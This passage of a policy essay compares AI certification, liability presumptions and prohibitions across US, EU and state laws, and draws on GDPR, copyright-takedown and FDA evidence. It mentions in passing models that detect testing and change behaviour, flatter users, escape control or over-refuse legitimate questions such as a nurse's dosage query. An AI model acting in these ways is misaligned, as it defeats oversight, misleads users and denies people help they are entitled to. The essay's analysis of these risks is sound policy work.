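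On the second step, Barrett and colleagues judged that the tests moderately supported the claim that Gemini did poorly on those tasks, but only weakly supported the claim that it lacked the dangerous abilities in real use. They concluded that tests of a model's behavior can't by themselves justify a decision with such high stakes. They held the case to the standard for a deployment decision, although DeepMind may have meant it only as research.

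As their review illustrates, the main advantage of a safety case over a test score is that outsiders can see which step is weak. But a safety case has no pass mark, so competent reviewers can disagree about the same one. Longer arguments are also more likely to fail. If a case depends on five independent steps and each is 95 percent likely to hold, there is only a 77 percent chance that all five do.

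### What the evidence leaves out

Most of this evidence applies only to the conditions in which it was collected. A braking system tested in a dry city may fail in its first snowstorm. Levy and Perl accept that their certificate becomes invalid if real conditions differ materially from the tested ones, and suggest a monitor that would make the car slow down or stop safely when this happens. A chatbot has no equivalent of a weather sensor, because its conditions include who is using it and why. Papakonstantinou, Canca and colleagues (2026), in *Closing the AI Trust Gap*, object that most evaluations examine only the model, not its users, its purpose or the people supervising it.

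OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model built to work for long periods without supervision. During limited use inside the company, the model failed in ways that existing tests had not detected. OpenAI paused access, wrote new tests based on those failures and added safeguards before letting employees use the model again. The company concluded that no fixed set of tests can anticipate every behavior.

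Updates cause a similar problem, because 30,000 trials of one version without a failure do not test the next version. Levy and Perl would require a new certificate after every material update. Recertifying is manageable if a computer can repeat the test overnight, but not if the evidence took years of driving to collect. Repeated testing also gives unsafe systems more chances to pass. If a developer tests 20 versions that each have a failure rate of 1 in 10,000, there is a 64 percent chance that at least one gets through 30,000 trials without a failure.

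A safety case based on what a model can't do may go out of date especially quickly. DeepMind's argument relies on its model lacking certain abilities. Barrett and colleagues note that some of these abilities also make AI products more useful, so the company is working to add them.

An average failure rate is misleading when some users are trying to misuse the system. If a safeguard fails once in 10,000 attempts, an ordinary user will probably never see it fail. Someone who makes 10,000 independent attempts has a 63 percent chance of getting past it at least once, and may then tell others how. In *ChatGPT Agent* (2025), the commentator ailabwatch judged that the shakiest assumption in OpenAI's safety case on misuse was that users could not keep getting around its safeguards.

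Evidence also can't cover a harm nobody has defined, and developers and reviewers may define the same harm differently. Blockport's *OpenAI releases Frontier Governance Framework for enterprises* reports that OpenAI counts an incident as a systemic risk if it could kill more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in property damage. Barrett and colleagues put the threshold for deaths at 100 to 1,000, so an accident that killed 60 people would count for OpenAI but not for them. Other harms may appear in neither definition. For example, a chatbot could pass every test for dangerous instructions and still tell users what they want to hear, which Papakonstantinou and colleagues say makes users more satisfied and the answers less reliable.

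Advanced AI systems can increasingly detect when someone is testing them and change their behavior, so a good test result may not predict what they do in use.

### Certificates with a narrow scope

These problems are less serious for a certificate that covers a specific claim and expires than for one that declares a chatbot safe in general. For example, an authority could certify that version 4.2 of a braking system misses fewer than 1 in 10,000 pedestrians in daylight, on dry roads and below 50 kilometers an hour. The certificate could lapse after a year or at the next material update. Anyone could repeat the test to find out whether the claim is false, but no similar test exists for a promise to develop AI responsibly.

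Certification would give buyers information they can't easily get themselves. Papakonstantinou and colleagues compare AI to the used-car market, where buyers who can't tell good cars from bad ones won't pay extra for a good one. In a 2026 survey they cite, 73 percent of 56 venture-capital practitioners agreed that companies with stronger responsible-AI practices are likely to do better financially, but only 14 percent rated their own ability to assess AI risks as good.

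A narrow certificate can still mislead people who don't read its terms. A parent may assume that a chatbot certified for refusing to explain how to make weapons is also suitable for a lonely 13-year-old. If the certificate carries legal protection, lawmakers can limit the damage by restricting that protection to claims about the harm the developer tested for. The certificate would then not protect the developer if the chatbot encouraged the child to stop eating.

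An authority could also certify a system in steps. Nobody has a sample of real conversations before launch, so the authority could first allow a few thousand monitored users and widen access as evidence accumulates. This resembles OpenAI's approach to its long-running model. Certifying in steps works for failures that are common and reversible, but a few thousand users may never encounter a one-in-a-million disaster, and the first one may be impossible to undo.

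### What a prohibition has to prove

Certifying a system requires showing how it will behave across a whole range of situations, while an authority or plaintiff enforcing a prohibition usually has to prove only one thing the system did. For example, a saved conversation can prove that a chatbot told a child how to hide an eating disorder, but 30,000 harmless conversations can't prove that it never will.

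But the plaintiff may also have to prove that the system caused the harm and that the defendant was responsible. Tran (2026) explains in *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* why this is difficult. AI systems are opaque and can change as they learn, and several companies may have contributed to one product. Those companies usually have the evidence, so the injured person may be unable to show a defect or negligence.

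The proof is easiest when there is one identifiable victim and the harm follows quickly. After a car hits a pedestrian, investigators can read the car's records to see whether its camera detected anyone. An Australian mayor considered suing OpenAI for defamation after ChatGPT falsely linked the mayor to a foreign bribery scandal. The false statement was available to read, but according to Tran, the difficulty was working out which country's law applied and who was responsible for a machine's words. The claim didn't go ahead.

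Responsibility is harder to establish when one company builds on another's model. Tran describes a firm in Southeast Asia that uses an American company's openly available model to make a medical chatbot. If the chatbot gives dangerous advice, a patient has a fairly clear claim against the local firm, but the law is unsettled on whether the American company is also liable.

Harms are hardest to prove when they are spread across many people, each of whom might have suffered the same harm anyway. Suppose an illness affects 10 in every 100,000 people, and heavy use of a chatbot raises this to 15. Among 10 million heavy users, 1,500 become ill, 500 of them because of the chatbot. Each patient can show only a one in three chance that the chatbot caused the illness. If courts require a preponderance of the evidence, meaning a probability above 50 percent, and the patients have no other evidence,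 all 1,500 lose, including the 500 with valid claims. If the chatbot instead raised the rate to 25, each patient could show a 60 percent chance, and all 2,500 would win, including 1,000 who would have become ill without it.

Lawmakers can prohibit conduct instead of harm, as San Francisco did with rent-setting software, so that regulators don't have to prove what caused a harm. If a law prohibited companies from offering romantic chatbots to children, regulators would only have to prove that a company had offered one. The ban would also cover romantic chatbots that do no harm.

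Tran describes reforms and proposals that would shift the burden of proof by having courts presume an AI system defective unless its developer shows otherwise. This helps victims who can't obtain the evidence, but it requires the developer to prove much the same thing as an applicant for a certificate. A developer may be able to overturn the presumption if it kept its test results and usage records. Without them, it could lose even if its system was harmless.

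## What AI laws give for a certificate and what they forbid

No test can show that a general AI system is safe in every situation, so it matters what the law gives a developer for passing one. Suppose an AI home-repair assistant, certified for electrical safety by a private verifier, tells a homeowner that a live wire is dead, and the homeowner suffers a severe burn. The homeowner sues the developer for negligence, with evidence that makes it 60 percent likely that the developer was careless. Without the certificate, the homeowner would win, because a plaintiff normally needs only a preponderance of the evidence, which means showing that the claim is more likely true than not.

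The statute determines how far the certificate changes this result. A legislature could let the jury weigh the certificate as evidence, or create a rebuttable presumption in the developer's favor. It could also make the certificate an affirmative defense, which defeats the claim once the developer proves that the certificate existed, even if the developer was careless. Immunity has much the same effect. Some laws instead allow a certified product onto the market without changing the rules for injury claims.

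### How California's reward shrank

California tried three of these options in one bill, SB 813, over about a year and a half. The bill, by state senator Jerry McNerney, is California's version of the voluntary certification that Fathom has promoted. Under the March 2025 text, the attorney general would designate private bodies to certify AI models and applications. Certification at the time of an injury would be an affirmative defense to claims for personal injury or property damage, except for intentional misconduct.

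The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 813* (2025), a staff analysis written for the bill's first hearing, points out that this defense also protected companies that used the developer's product. In its example, a company puts a certified driving system in its fleet, notices serious safety problems and sends the cars out anyway. If a car then killed a pedestrian, the family could recover nothing from the company or the developer. The homeowner would also lose, even with overwhelming proof of carelessness. The bill's only penalty was that the certifier might lose its designation.

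McNerney agreed to replace the defense with a rebuttable presumption that the developer of a certified system exercised reasonable care. A plaintiff could overcome it with admissible evidence that the court found contrary to the presumption. The California Senate Committee on Appropriations' *SB 813* (2025), which analyzes this version, warns that the Justice Department might face significant costs in designating the certifiers.

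The presumption was probably worth much less than it sounds. The homeowner had to prove carelessness anyway, and the same evidence would rebut the presumption, after which the case would continue much as if there were no certificate. A presumption this easy to rebut mainly defeats plaintiffs who have no evidence about the developer's conduct, and most of them would lose a negligence case even without the presumption.

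In January 2026 McNerney rewrote the bill again. The California Senate Rules Committee's *SB 813* (2026) describes a new state commission that would designate the certifiers, now called independent verification organizations. The new version no longer included the presumption. TechNet, a trade association of technology companies, complained that the framework "lacks clear incentives". The complaint had some merit, because a developer would have paid for a certificate that gave it no stated advantage in court.

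The June 2026 version of SB 813 had the commission write two sets of standards, a minimum set for complying with state law and an advanced set for systems that went well beyond it. McNerney then agreed to add a clause on how courts should treat an audit, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813* (2026). The legislature kept that clause but removed the commission and both sets of standards before the bill became law on September 9.

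CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) reproduces the enacted text and earlier versions. California's Government Operations Agency must publish criteria for choosing verifiers by January 1, 2028, covering their expertise, staff and independence. Developers don't have to hire a verifier. A verifier may charge the company it assesses a reasonable market rate, but the fee may not depend on the result. In a lawsuit over harm from an AI system, the fact that an audit took place under a standard identified under the act is "relevant to, but not conclusive of, the action". The enacted text contains no presumption, affirmative defense or immunity.

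In the homeowner's case, the jury could therefore hear about the audit and decide how much it proves. If the audit lowers the chance that the developer was careless from 60 to 55 percent, the homeowner still wins, but if it lowers the chance to 45 percent, the developer wins.

The state now chooses the verifiers but doesn't define acceptable AI conduct, which makes the audit clause hard to apply. The agency has to identify existing standards only as part of deciding who qualifies as a verifier, so a court may have to decide which of those standards count. The act also defines a covered audit as a check on the internal controls a company needs to comply with state law. An auditor could therefore find excellent record-keeping at a company whose assistant gives dangerous advice about wiring.

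### Why both sides objected

Some consumer advocates and some technology companies opposed SB 813. The Consumer Attorneys of California, who represent injured people, argued that courts already consider whether a defendant followed industry standards. They said a developer could use its compliance with a certifier's good standards as evidence of care, but the homeowner shouldn't lose a valid claim because the standards were poor. The enacted clause is close to what these lawyers had described as existing law.

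A coalition that included the Children's Advocacy Institute warned that a developer could recklessly cut corners and keep its protection. That protection would have continued even while the attorney general was removing the certifier's designation. The Judiciary Committee's staff added that certifiers would compete for customers and could lower their standards to attract them. Certifiers would have audited their own independence, and the attorney general could not have modified their plans. Fathom, the bill's sponsor, expected only a handful of organizations to qualify as certifiers, including itself.

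The California Chamber of Commerce objected that the first version did not explain terms such as "heightened care" and "significant harm". It also doubted that the attorney general's office had the technical expertise to choose certifiers. In 2026 it argued that no seven commissioners could know enough about medicine, finance, transportation and cybersecurity to set standards for all of them. TechNet preferred established bodies such as the International Organization for Standardization and warned that developers would face conflicting definitions of good practice in different states.

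The final act leaves out the state-written standards, which addresses many of these objections. But without them, developers can't learn from the act what they must do to be considered careful. The academics and other experts who supported the 2025 bill saw this flexibility as an advantage, because AI changes too quickly for an ordinary agency to keep up.

SB 813 may matter most as preparation for later laws. As of July 2026, California had not enacted any bill that required independent audits of AI systems, although early versions of several bills included that requirement. In a letter about a related bill, business groups called the supply of AI auditors and auditing standards "virtually non-existent". If SB 813 creates a group of competent verifiers, a future legislature could require audits and there would already be people to do them. In a statement on the signing, published by the California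 Senate, McNerney called SB 813 the first AI safety law of its kind in the nation. It takes effect on January 1.

### A stronger presumption in Ohio and Minnesota

Bills in two other states offer the developer more. The Ohio General Assembly's *H. B. No. 628*, as introduced, would have the attorney general license each verifier for particular risks. The developer of a verified system would get a presumption against liability, but only if the injury arose from a risk that the verifier was licensed to check and did check. The certificate for electrical safety would not help the developer if the assistant told the homeowner to mix two cleaning products that give off a poisonous gas when combined.

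To overcome Ohio's presumption, a plaintiff needs clear and convincing evidence, a higher standard than the usual preponderance of the evidence. Courts don't define it as a percentage, but if it requires a probability of about 75 percent, the homeowner with a 60 percent case loses. If 100 homeowners brought equally strong cases, about 60 would have been injured by careless developers, and none of them would be compensated. Under the usual standard, all 100 would win, including about 40 whose developers had been careful.

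A threshold that high makes sense only if wrongly holding a developer liable does much more harm than wrongly clearing one, and the Ohio bill gives no reason to think so. The certificate may also count twice under the bill. A court could treat it as evidence that the developer was careful, and then demand stronger proof of carelessness because of it.

The Minnesota Legislature's *SF 4636* (2026) attaches nearly the same conditions to its presumption but doesn't specify how much evidence a plaintiff needs to rebut it. The homeowner's case would depend on how much the courts required. Verification is voluntary in both bills.

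To keep verifiers honest, both bills require the state to revoke a verifier's license if a system it approved causes a material harm that the verifier was supposed to prevent. This rule is strict for verifiers that approve many systems. If a verifier has approved 100 systems, and each has a 1 percent chance of causing such a harm in a given year, the verifier has a 63 percent chance of facing revocation that year, even if the state had accepted a 1 percent risk for each system. Officials may let the verifier try to fix the problem first. Without that leniency, careful verifiers would have a reason to refuse any system with a noticeable risk, which would produce many false positives.

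A verifier may also change its methods as soon as it notifies the state, and officials then have six months to reject the change. This lets verifiers keep up with new technology. But someone injured during those months could face a presumption based on a method that the state later finds inadequate.

### Immunity in return for disclosure

The U.S. Senate's *Responsible Innovation and Safe Expertise Act of 2025* (2025), or RISE Act, is a bill by Senator Cynthia Lummis that would give AI developers immunity from civil liability for errors their product makes when a licensed professional, such as a doctor, uses it to serve a client. The developer would not have to pass a test to qualify, but would have to publish certain documents before releasing the product and keep them up to date.

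The model card describes the product's training data, test results, intended uses and limitations. The model specification contains the instructions that shape the product's behavior, including hidden prompts, any guiding document used in training, and the directions given to people who rate its answers. The developer may withhold only trade secrets unrelated to safety, and must justify each omission in writing. It must also give professionals clear documentation of the product's known failures and suitable uses.

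A developer can be immune from liability without anyone finding its product safe. It could truthfully report that its medical assistant gets one dose in 20 wrong and still be immune, as long as selling it was not reckless. The idea is that a doctor who knows the error rate can check each dose, and remains liable for failing to take proper care. This is reasonable when the doctor can spot the mistake. If the doctor takes every sensible precaution and still misses it, the patient may be unable to recover damages from either the doctor or the developer.

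The deadline for updates leaves another gap. A developer has 30 days to revise its documents after it discovers a serious new way the product fails. It loses immunity only if missing the deadline causes a later injury. If it discovers a dosing error on March 1, warns nobody, and the error harms a patient on March 20, the developer can still be immune unless its silence was reckless.

The bill would override state law for the claims it covers, but not for fraud or knowing misrepresentation. It would not affect the homeowner, who used the repair assistant without a professional.

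### Audits that developers can't decline

The U.S. House of Representatives' *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026) would make verification compulsory. Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan released it as a discussion draft in June 2026. It would apply to companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue that have trained a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Each would have to hire a licensed verifier within a year of the law's passage, and again every six months. A federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation would license the verifiers.

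The verifier would assess whether the developer has reduced catastrophic risk enough that a model's expected benefits outweigh what remains. The draft defines a catastrophic risk as a risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of causing more than $1 billion in property damage, in specified ways. These include helping someone make a biological weapon, carrying out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, and escaping the developer's control.

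This nearly writes error-cost analysis into a statute. Suppose a model would bring $5 billion in benefits but might cause a $1 trillion disaster. It passes if the chance of the disaster is below 1 in 200. A verifier who estimates the chance at 1 in 1,000 would approve the developer's precautions, but one who estimates it at 1 in 100 would not. Current tests can't reliably show which verifier is right.

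A developer wouldn't have to wait for a favorable report before releasing a model, because the licenses are for verifiers, not models, and audits follow a set schedule. It could owe up to $1 million a day for failing to hire a verifier, denying it access, failing to file reports or keep records, or misreporting the results, but not for rejecting the verifier's advice. The draft separately penalizes a developer that doesn't follow its own published safety framework, but a developer could comply fully with a weak one. The center could add rules on when a developer must take corrective action.

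If the verifier finds that a developer's failure to comply poses an imminent catastrophic risk, it must refer the matter to the attorney general within seven days. The attorney general could then ask a court to order the developer to comply.

SB 315, a bill that the Illinois legislature passed in 2026, would give auditors an easier task. As the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection explains, large developers would have to hire an auditor every year to check their internal controls and whether they had substantially complied with the law. The auditor wouldn't have to decide whether a model's benefits outweigh its risks. This makes the result more reliable, but the public learns less about whether the model is dangerous.

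Anthropic has supported different versions of compulsory evaluation. In a June 2026 essay, Dario Amodei compared advanced AI models to airplanes and argued that the government should block or reverse the release of models that do not meet high safety standards. In a policy framework released with the essay, Anthropic suggested exploring licenses for evaluators. In October, Politico published a confidential bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. The bill would not require evaluators to have a license, and it would let the government block a model only by showing a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk.

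The bill puts the burden of proof on the government, as a prohibition does, whereas the essay's comparison with airplanes suggests putting it on the developer. Suppose tests leave a 5 percent chance that a model would help someone build a biological weapon within the next three years. A developer that had to rule out this danger could not release the model, but if the government had to prove the danger was imminent, it would probably lose and the developer could release the model.

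### What Europe forbids

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 contains both prohibitions and a form of certification. Article 5 has banned eight practices since February 2, 2025. The maximum fine for violating these bans is €35 million or 7 percent of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, though small companies face the lower of the two.

| Forbidden practice | Threshold or main exception |
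|---|---|
| Manipulative or deceptive techniques | Must seriously distort a person's decision and cause significant harm, or be reasonably likely to |
| Exploiting a person's age, disability, or social or economic situation | Same kind of threshold |
| Scoring people on their social behavior or personal traits | Must lead to unfavorable treatment that is disproportionate, unjustified or unrelated to where the data came from |
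| Predicting whether someone will commit a crime | Banned only if based solely on profiling or personality traits |
| Building facial recognition databases by indiscriminately collecting images online or from security cameras | No exception |
| Inferring emotions at work or in education | Allowed for medical or safety reasons |
| Using biometric data to infer traits such as race, religion or sexual orientation | Does not cover labeling or filtering lawfully acquired biometric data |
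| Identifying people in public by their biometric data in real time, for law enforcement | Allowed for narrow purposes, such as finding a missing person or stopping an imminent threat to life, normally with prior authorization |

Some of these bans, like antitrust's per se rule, don't require proof of harm. A company breaks the law just by building a facial recognition database from indiscriminately collected photographs. Likewise, a call center may not use software to infer its employees' moods, even if it only wants to know who needs help with a difficult customer. The ban could be prohibiting a harmless use in that case, but the authority can prove the breach from what the software does.

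The first two bans require evidence about effects, as the rule of reason does. Suppose an AI repair assistant persuades elderly customers to pay for work they don't need. The authority would have to show that the assistant deceived them or exploited their age, seriously distorted their decisions, and caused or was likely to cause significant harm. If each customer lost only €40, the authority and the company might argue at length about whether the harm was significant. This threshold protects ordinary advertising but also excludes some small frauds, which consumer protection law may still cover.

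### What Europe's certificate allows

The AI Act classifies certain uses that Article 5 doesn't prohibit as high-risk, including software that screens job applicants or decides who can get a loan. The provider of such a system must meet requirements on data quality, accuracy, human oversight and other matters. It must also complete a conformity assessment before selling the system, so the requirement works like a license. The provider can do the assessment itself for most of the listed uses, but some biometric systems and AI components of regulated products need an outside assessor.

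Providers can make the assessment easier by following a harmonized standard, which is a technical standard that European standards bodies write at the Commission's request. It takes legal effect once the EU publishes a reference to it in its Official Journal. Under Article 40, an authority must presume that a high-risk system built to the standard meets the legal requirements that the standard covers. A provider may use another method, but must itself show that the method is good enough. A firm can check its own position against published conditions, as it can with the block exemptions in European antitrust law.

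Despite the presumption, an authority can try to show that a hiring program fails the requirements. It can also demand changes to a program that meets them but still endangers people's health, safety or fundamental rights. The presumption covers only compliance with the AI Act, so it doesn't by itself defeat a lawsuit by a rejected applicant. A provider that follows the standard mainly gets access to the market and less argument with officials.

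Such a presumption is useful only once the standards are finished. Most of the Act's high-risk rules were originally due to start on August 2, 2026, but work on the standards fell behind. In November 2025 the Commission proposed delaying the rules until standards and other guidance were available, but no later than December 2, 2027 for uses such as hiring and August 2, 2028 for AI in regulated products. Waiting lets harmful systems stay in use longer, but if the rules started without standards, each provider would have to guess what counts as adequate accuracy or oversight.

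### Texas and the proof of intent

The Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act (TRAIGA) took effect on January 1, 2026. It forbids developing or deploying an AI system with the intent to encourage self-harm, violence or crime, or to discriminate unlawfully against a protected group. It also bans certain other uses, such as producing child sexual abuse material.

Proving intent is difficult. If a hiring program rejects twice as many women as equally qualified men, that difference alone does not establish a violation. The attorney general needs other evidence, such as an email in which a manager asks for fewer women. The repair assistant's mistake about the wire would not break the law because nobody intended it. The act therefore risks few false positives but leaves many harmful systems to other laws.

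Only the attorney general can enforce the act, and must first give a company 60 days to fix the violation. The act also presumes that the company used reasonable care. A company has a defense if it discovers the violation through its own testing, or through an internal review while substantially following a recognized risk-management framework, such as the one published by the National Institute of Standards and Technology. Following the framework without discovering the violation isn't enough for this defense.

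This defense is poorly suited to a ban on intentional conduct, because a company usually knows what it intended without running a test. It might help a large company whose managers discover that one team deliberately built a discriminatory program. The requirement to prove intent protects most developers much more than the framework does.

### Who has to prove what

Of the laws and proposals in the table, only Europe's high-risk rules make it illegal to sell a system solely because it lacks the required assessment. The American ones mostly allow the sale of unproven systems, and differ in how hard they make it to win a case after something goes wrong.

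| Law or proposal | Burden of proof | Conduct it doesn't mention |
|---|---|---|
| California SB 813, as enacted | Injured person proves the claim; the court can consider an audit | Left to ordinary law |
| Ohio bill | Injured person needs clear and convincing evidence if the system was verified for that risk | Left to ordinary law |
| Minnesota bill | Injured person must rebut a presumption of unstated strength | Left to ordinary law |
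| RISE Act | Developer would probably have to show that it made the disclosures; injured person would then have to show recklessness or willful misconduct | Left to ordinary law, including use without a professional |
| Great American AI Act draft | Developer must give its verifier the evidence; the government proves violations | No compulsory audit for smaller developers or lesser harms |
| Anthropic's leaked bill | Government must show a court an imminent catastrophic risk to block a model | Government can't block the model under the bill |
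| EU AI Act, Article 5 | Authority proves the forbidden practice | Lawful unless other parts of the Act or other laws apply |
| EU AI Act, high-risk rules | Provider shows conformity before sale, with a presumption if it followed a harmonized standard | No conformity assessment required |
| Texas TRAIGA | Attorney general proves a violation, usually including intent | Left to ordinary law |

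## How firms respond: conduct given up and tests gamed

Developers will change what they build in response to AI laws. Some will give up acceptable products, which is a chilling effect. Others will turn to evasion, complying with a rule's wording or passing its test while still doing the harm it was meant to prevent. It is too early to measure much of this. Texas's act is less than a year old, and California's SB 813 doesn't take effect until January 1. Europe's bans have applied since February 2025, but a company that drops an idea may leave no record of it. The studies below measured responses to older rules in other industries, not to AI laws, and some of their results apply to AI much better than others.

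### Apps that left or never arrived

The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) took effect in May 2018. It works mainly as a prohibition, because companies can launch apps without approval but authorities can fine them up to €20 million or 4 percent of annual revenue, whichever is larger. It also imposes costly duties, such as protecting users' data by design.

In *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (2022), Janßen, Kesler and colleagues tracked 4.1 million apps on Google Play, the main Android app store. Before GDPR, about 100,000 apps left the store each quarter. Around the time the law took effect, that number rose to 600,000. Launches of new apps then fell by 47 percent.

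The apps that left had few users, so their departure probably did the public little harm. The apps that were never launched matter more, because developers can't tell in advance which apps will succeed. The number of new apps that reached 100,000 installations within a given time fell by 40 percent, nearly as much as launches overall. If the law had discouraged only weak ideas, that number would have barely changed. Janßen and colleagues used a model of how readily people substitute one app for another to estimate that users will eventually lose about a third of the benefit they get from apps.

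They also surveyed 650 German developers. One in seven had removed an app because of the new requirements and costs, and one in eleven had decided not to launch an app that was already built. More than a third complained that they didn't know enough about the law's details. One respondent had withdrawn several small apps because the legal situation was unclear.

Researchers at the University of Oxford (2022) replied that Google had caused much of the exodus. In December 2017 Google announced that apps would have to work with newer versions of Android, and it then removed many that developers had abandoned. On a single day more than a month before the GDPR took effect, the store lost 116,654 apps, which looks more like a purge by Google than thousands of separate decisions by developers. Apple had been removing old apps from its store all along and saw no comparable drop.

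This objection is strong against the figures on departures but weaker against those on launches, because Janßen and colleagues found that launches fell by about half on Apple's store too. But they had no good comparison group. About 42 percent of apps by EU developers disappeared within a year, but so did 38 to 50 percent of apps from six distant countries, including Japan and India. Either the law affected developers outside the EU too, or apps were disappearing worldwide for some other reason.

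Apps that asked for no sensitive permissions, such as access to a phone's location or contacts, give a rough idea of how many harmless apps were involved. Within a quarter, 15.6 percent of them left, compared with a normal rate of about 4 percent for all apps. If the law was responsible, it drove out many apps that posed little threat to privacy, but if Google was responsible, the figure isn't evidence about the law. Apps that asked for sensitive permissions left at nearly twice the rate, 29.7 percent, and that gap is better evidence of the law's effect. But some of those apps were the ones the law was meant to discourage.

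The gain in privacy was modest. The share of new apps asking for at least one sensitive permission fell from about 50 to 44 percent, and part of that decline had begun earlier.

The result on launches probably applies best to small companies that build products on someone else's AI model. Like app developers, they can launch a product cheaply and can't predict whether it will succeed. The result is much weaker evidence about the few companies that train the largest models, which have lawyers and would hardly abandon their main product over the cost of compliance.

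### Lawful posts that platforms removed

Researchers can observe acceptable conduct being blocked more directly under copyright law, because they can look at what a platform removed. The US Digital Millennium Copyright Act of 1998 gives online platforms a safe harbor from liability for what their users post. To keep it, a platform has to remove material promptly when a copyright owner sends a notice. A platform that ignores a valid notice risks a lawsuit. If it obeys an invalid one, the user loses the post but the platform loses very little.

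*Notice and Takedown in Everyday Practice* (Urban, Karaganis and Schofield, 2016) examined a random sample from 108 million removal requests, most of them about Google's search results. Nearly 30 percent were of questionable validity. One request in 25 targeted material that wasn't the work the sender claimed to own. According to TorrentFreak's *28% of Piracy Takedown Requests Are “Questionable”*, Google acted on 97.5 percent of requests. If it acted on questionable requests at the same rate, it honored about 290 of them for every 1,000 requests it received.

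Not all of those removals were mistakes. The only problem with about half of the doubtful requests was that they didn't identify the work or the copy clearly enough, and the copy may well have been illegal. Google helped fund the research and has an interest in showing that notices are unreliable, although Urban and colleagues report that it had no influence on the methods or results.

In 2004, the Dutch group Bits of Freedom posted a famous 19th-century essay with ten internet providers and then sent them false copyright complaints, according to a review by the Stanford Center for Internet and Society (2021). Seven removed the essay, although its copyright had long expired. But the error rate depends heavily on who complains. In a study of Israeli websites, at least 88 percent of the genuine copyright requests targeted clear infringements, and only 5 percent targeted material that was probably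 lawful.

Notices also affect what people post afterward. In one survey of 1,296 people, 75 percent said that receiving a notice would make them less likely to write about certain topics online. Other researchers followed nearly 10,000 Twitter accounts that had received notices and found that they posted only 3.2 percent less. The two studies measured different things, but the gap is a good reason to distrust company surveys about how much a proposed AI law would discourage them.

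Users can challenge a mistaken removal, but only 34 percent of the people surveyed said they would, and women and people who worried about privacy were less willing. In a French government survey that asked people about the last time a platform had blocked their upload, 56 percent of those who challenged the decision won. People with good cases are more likely to complain, so the error rate for all blocked uploads was probably lower.

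The Future of Free Speech's *An Assessment of Social Media Content Removal in France, Germany, and Sweden* reports that between 87.5 and 99.7 percent of the deleted comments it examined were legal. This is weak evidence that the threat of fines chills speech, because platforms and page owners would delete spam and insults anyway.

An AI developer could face the same lopsided incentives. Suppose a nurse asks a chatbot what dose of a common painkiller is dangerous. If the law penalizes the developer for an answer that helps someone commit suicide but not for refusing the nurse, refusing is safer for the developer. The comparison with platforms is imperfect, because a platform loses little by removing one post, while a developer sells answers and will lose customers if its chatbot refuses too many questions.

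Lawmakers can correct the incentive by making firms pay for wrongful blocking. Fiala and Husovec tested this in an experiment included in the Stanford review. Users paid a deposit to challenge a removal before an independent body, and if they won, the platform had to reimburse them. The participants playing platforms then removed lawful material less often, and more users challenged mistakes.

### The first device of its kind

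Firms need permission from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to sell high-risk medical devices, such as coronary stents. Ariel Stern's *Innovation under Regulatory Uncertainty* (2017) finds that approval took 7.2 months, or 34 percent, longer for the first device of each kind than for the next ones. Stern estimates that a delay this long adds at least 7 percent to the total cost of bringing a new high-risk device to market.

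Stern found little connection between approval times and technological novelty, which suggests that the delay does not mainly reflect the difficulty of judging new technology. Implantable defibrillators, which correct dangerous heart rhythms, are an example. FDAnews' *Regulatory Uncertainty Slows Approvals of Novel Devices* explains that the FDA first approved one in 1983. From 1998 the agency put some modified versions in a new product category, and these also took longer to approve, although its reviewers had 15 years of experience with defibrillators.

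The main problem was that nobody had written down what evidence the FDA wanted, so companies didn't know what data to collect and reviewers didn't know how to assess it. Smith School of Business' *Counting the Costs, and Opportunities, of Medical Tech Regulation* reports that after the FDA published guidance for nine kinds of device, later applicants got approval about 40 percent faster.

Small companies seem to have avoided pioneering new devices. The share of financially constrained firms was 25 to 52 percent lower among pioneers than among the companies that followed them. This is consistent with a chilling effect but doesn't prove one, because small firms may also have avoided this for reasons unrelated to the FDA, such as the cost of research. The approval records also don't include devices that firms never submitted, so those can't be counted.

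*Regulating the Innovators* (Rogers, 2025) offers stronger evidence of cause and effect by comparing established types of device for which the FDA relaxed its requirements with similar types for which it did not. When the FDA moved a type from its strictest class to the middle one, patent filings and device submissions rose by 140 to 315 percent relative to the other types. The increase was largest among small firms with little experience of the FDA. In a survey that Rogers cites, companies put the average cost of approval at $75 million in the strictest class and $24 million in the middle one.

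Testing also has benefits that these figures leave out. Grennan and Town (2015), in *Regulating Innovation with Uncertain Quality*, compared medical devices in the United States with those in Europe, which required less evidence. Tests delayed devices and raised costs, but doctors also learned from them which devices worked. In their model, the US requirements were about as strict as they should have been, and Europe would have gained from more testing. Europe has since tightened its rules. According to *The European Medical Device Ecosystem*, until 2026 the claim that the resulting delays reduce innovation rested largely on companies' own accounts.

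AI products resemble medical devices more than drugs. Drugs are fairly similar to one another, regulators have tested them for decades, and earlier studies found that regulators approve the first drug of its kind faster than later ones. AI products vary even more than devices do, and hardly any have settled criteria. If an AI licensing office opened before publishing its criteria, the first applicants in each category would probably wait longer for approval than later ones.

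### Whom each design deters

A vague ban and a costly test discourage different companies. Suppose two companies each want to sell a safe program that checks photographs of wounds for infection. Under a vague ban, each runs a 1 percent risk that an authority will wrongly condemn its program and fine it $300 million. Under certification, each has to spend $1 million on tests.

| | Established company | Startup |
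|---|---|---|
| Expected profit from the program | $2 million | $500,000 |
| Most it can lose | $300 million | $2 million |
| Expected loss from a wrongful fine | $3 million | $20,000 |
| Decision under the vague ban | Gives up | Goes ahead |
| Cost of the certificate | $1 million | $1 million |
| Decision under certification | Goes ahead | Gives up |

The ban deters the established company because it has more to lose. It would also deter a founder who couldn't accept even a small risk of ruin, just as the people most worried about privacy were the least willing to challenge a takedown. The certificate deters the startup because the test costs the same however few customers the startup has. The problem is worse for a novel product because its developer also has to work out what evidence the authority will accept.

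Laws often both threaten penalties and impose compliance costs. The GDPR threatened large fines, but many developers also paid for legal advice, and some had to appoint a data protection officer. These costs may be why so many small developers complained about the law, even though they didn't need a certificate.

A safe harbor or a more clearly worded ban helps the cautious company. The startup needs a cheaper test, published criteria or a subsidy, because a clearer ban doesn't help it if the certificate still costs $1 million.

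### Mergers just below the reporting line

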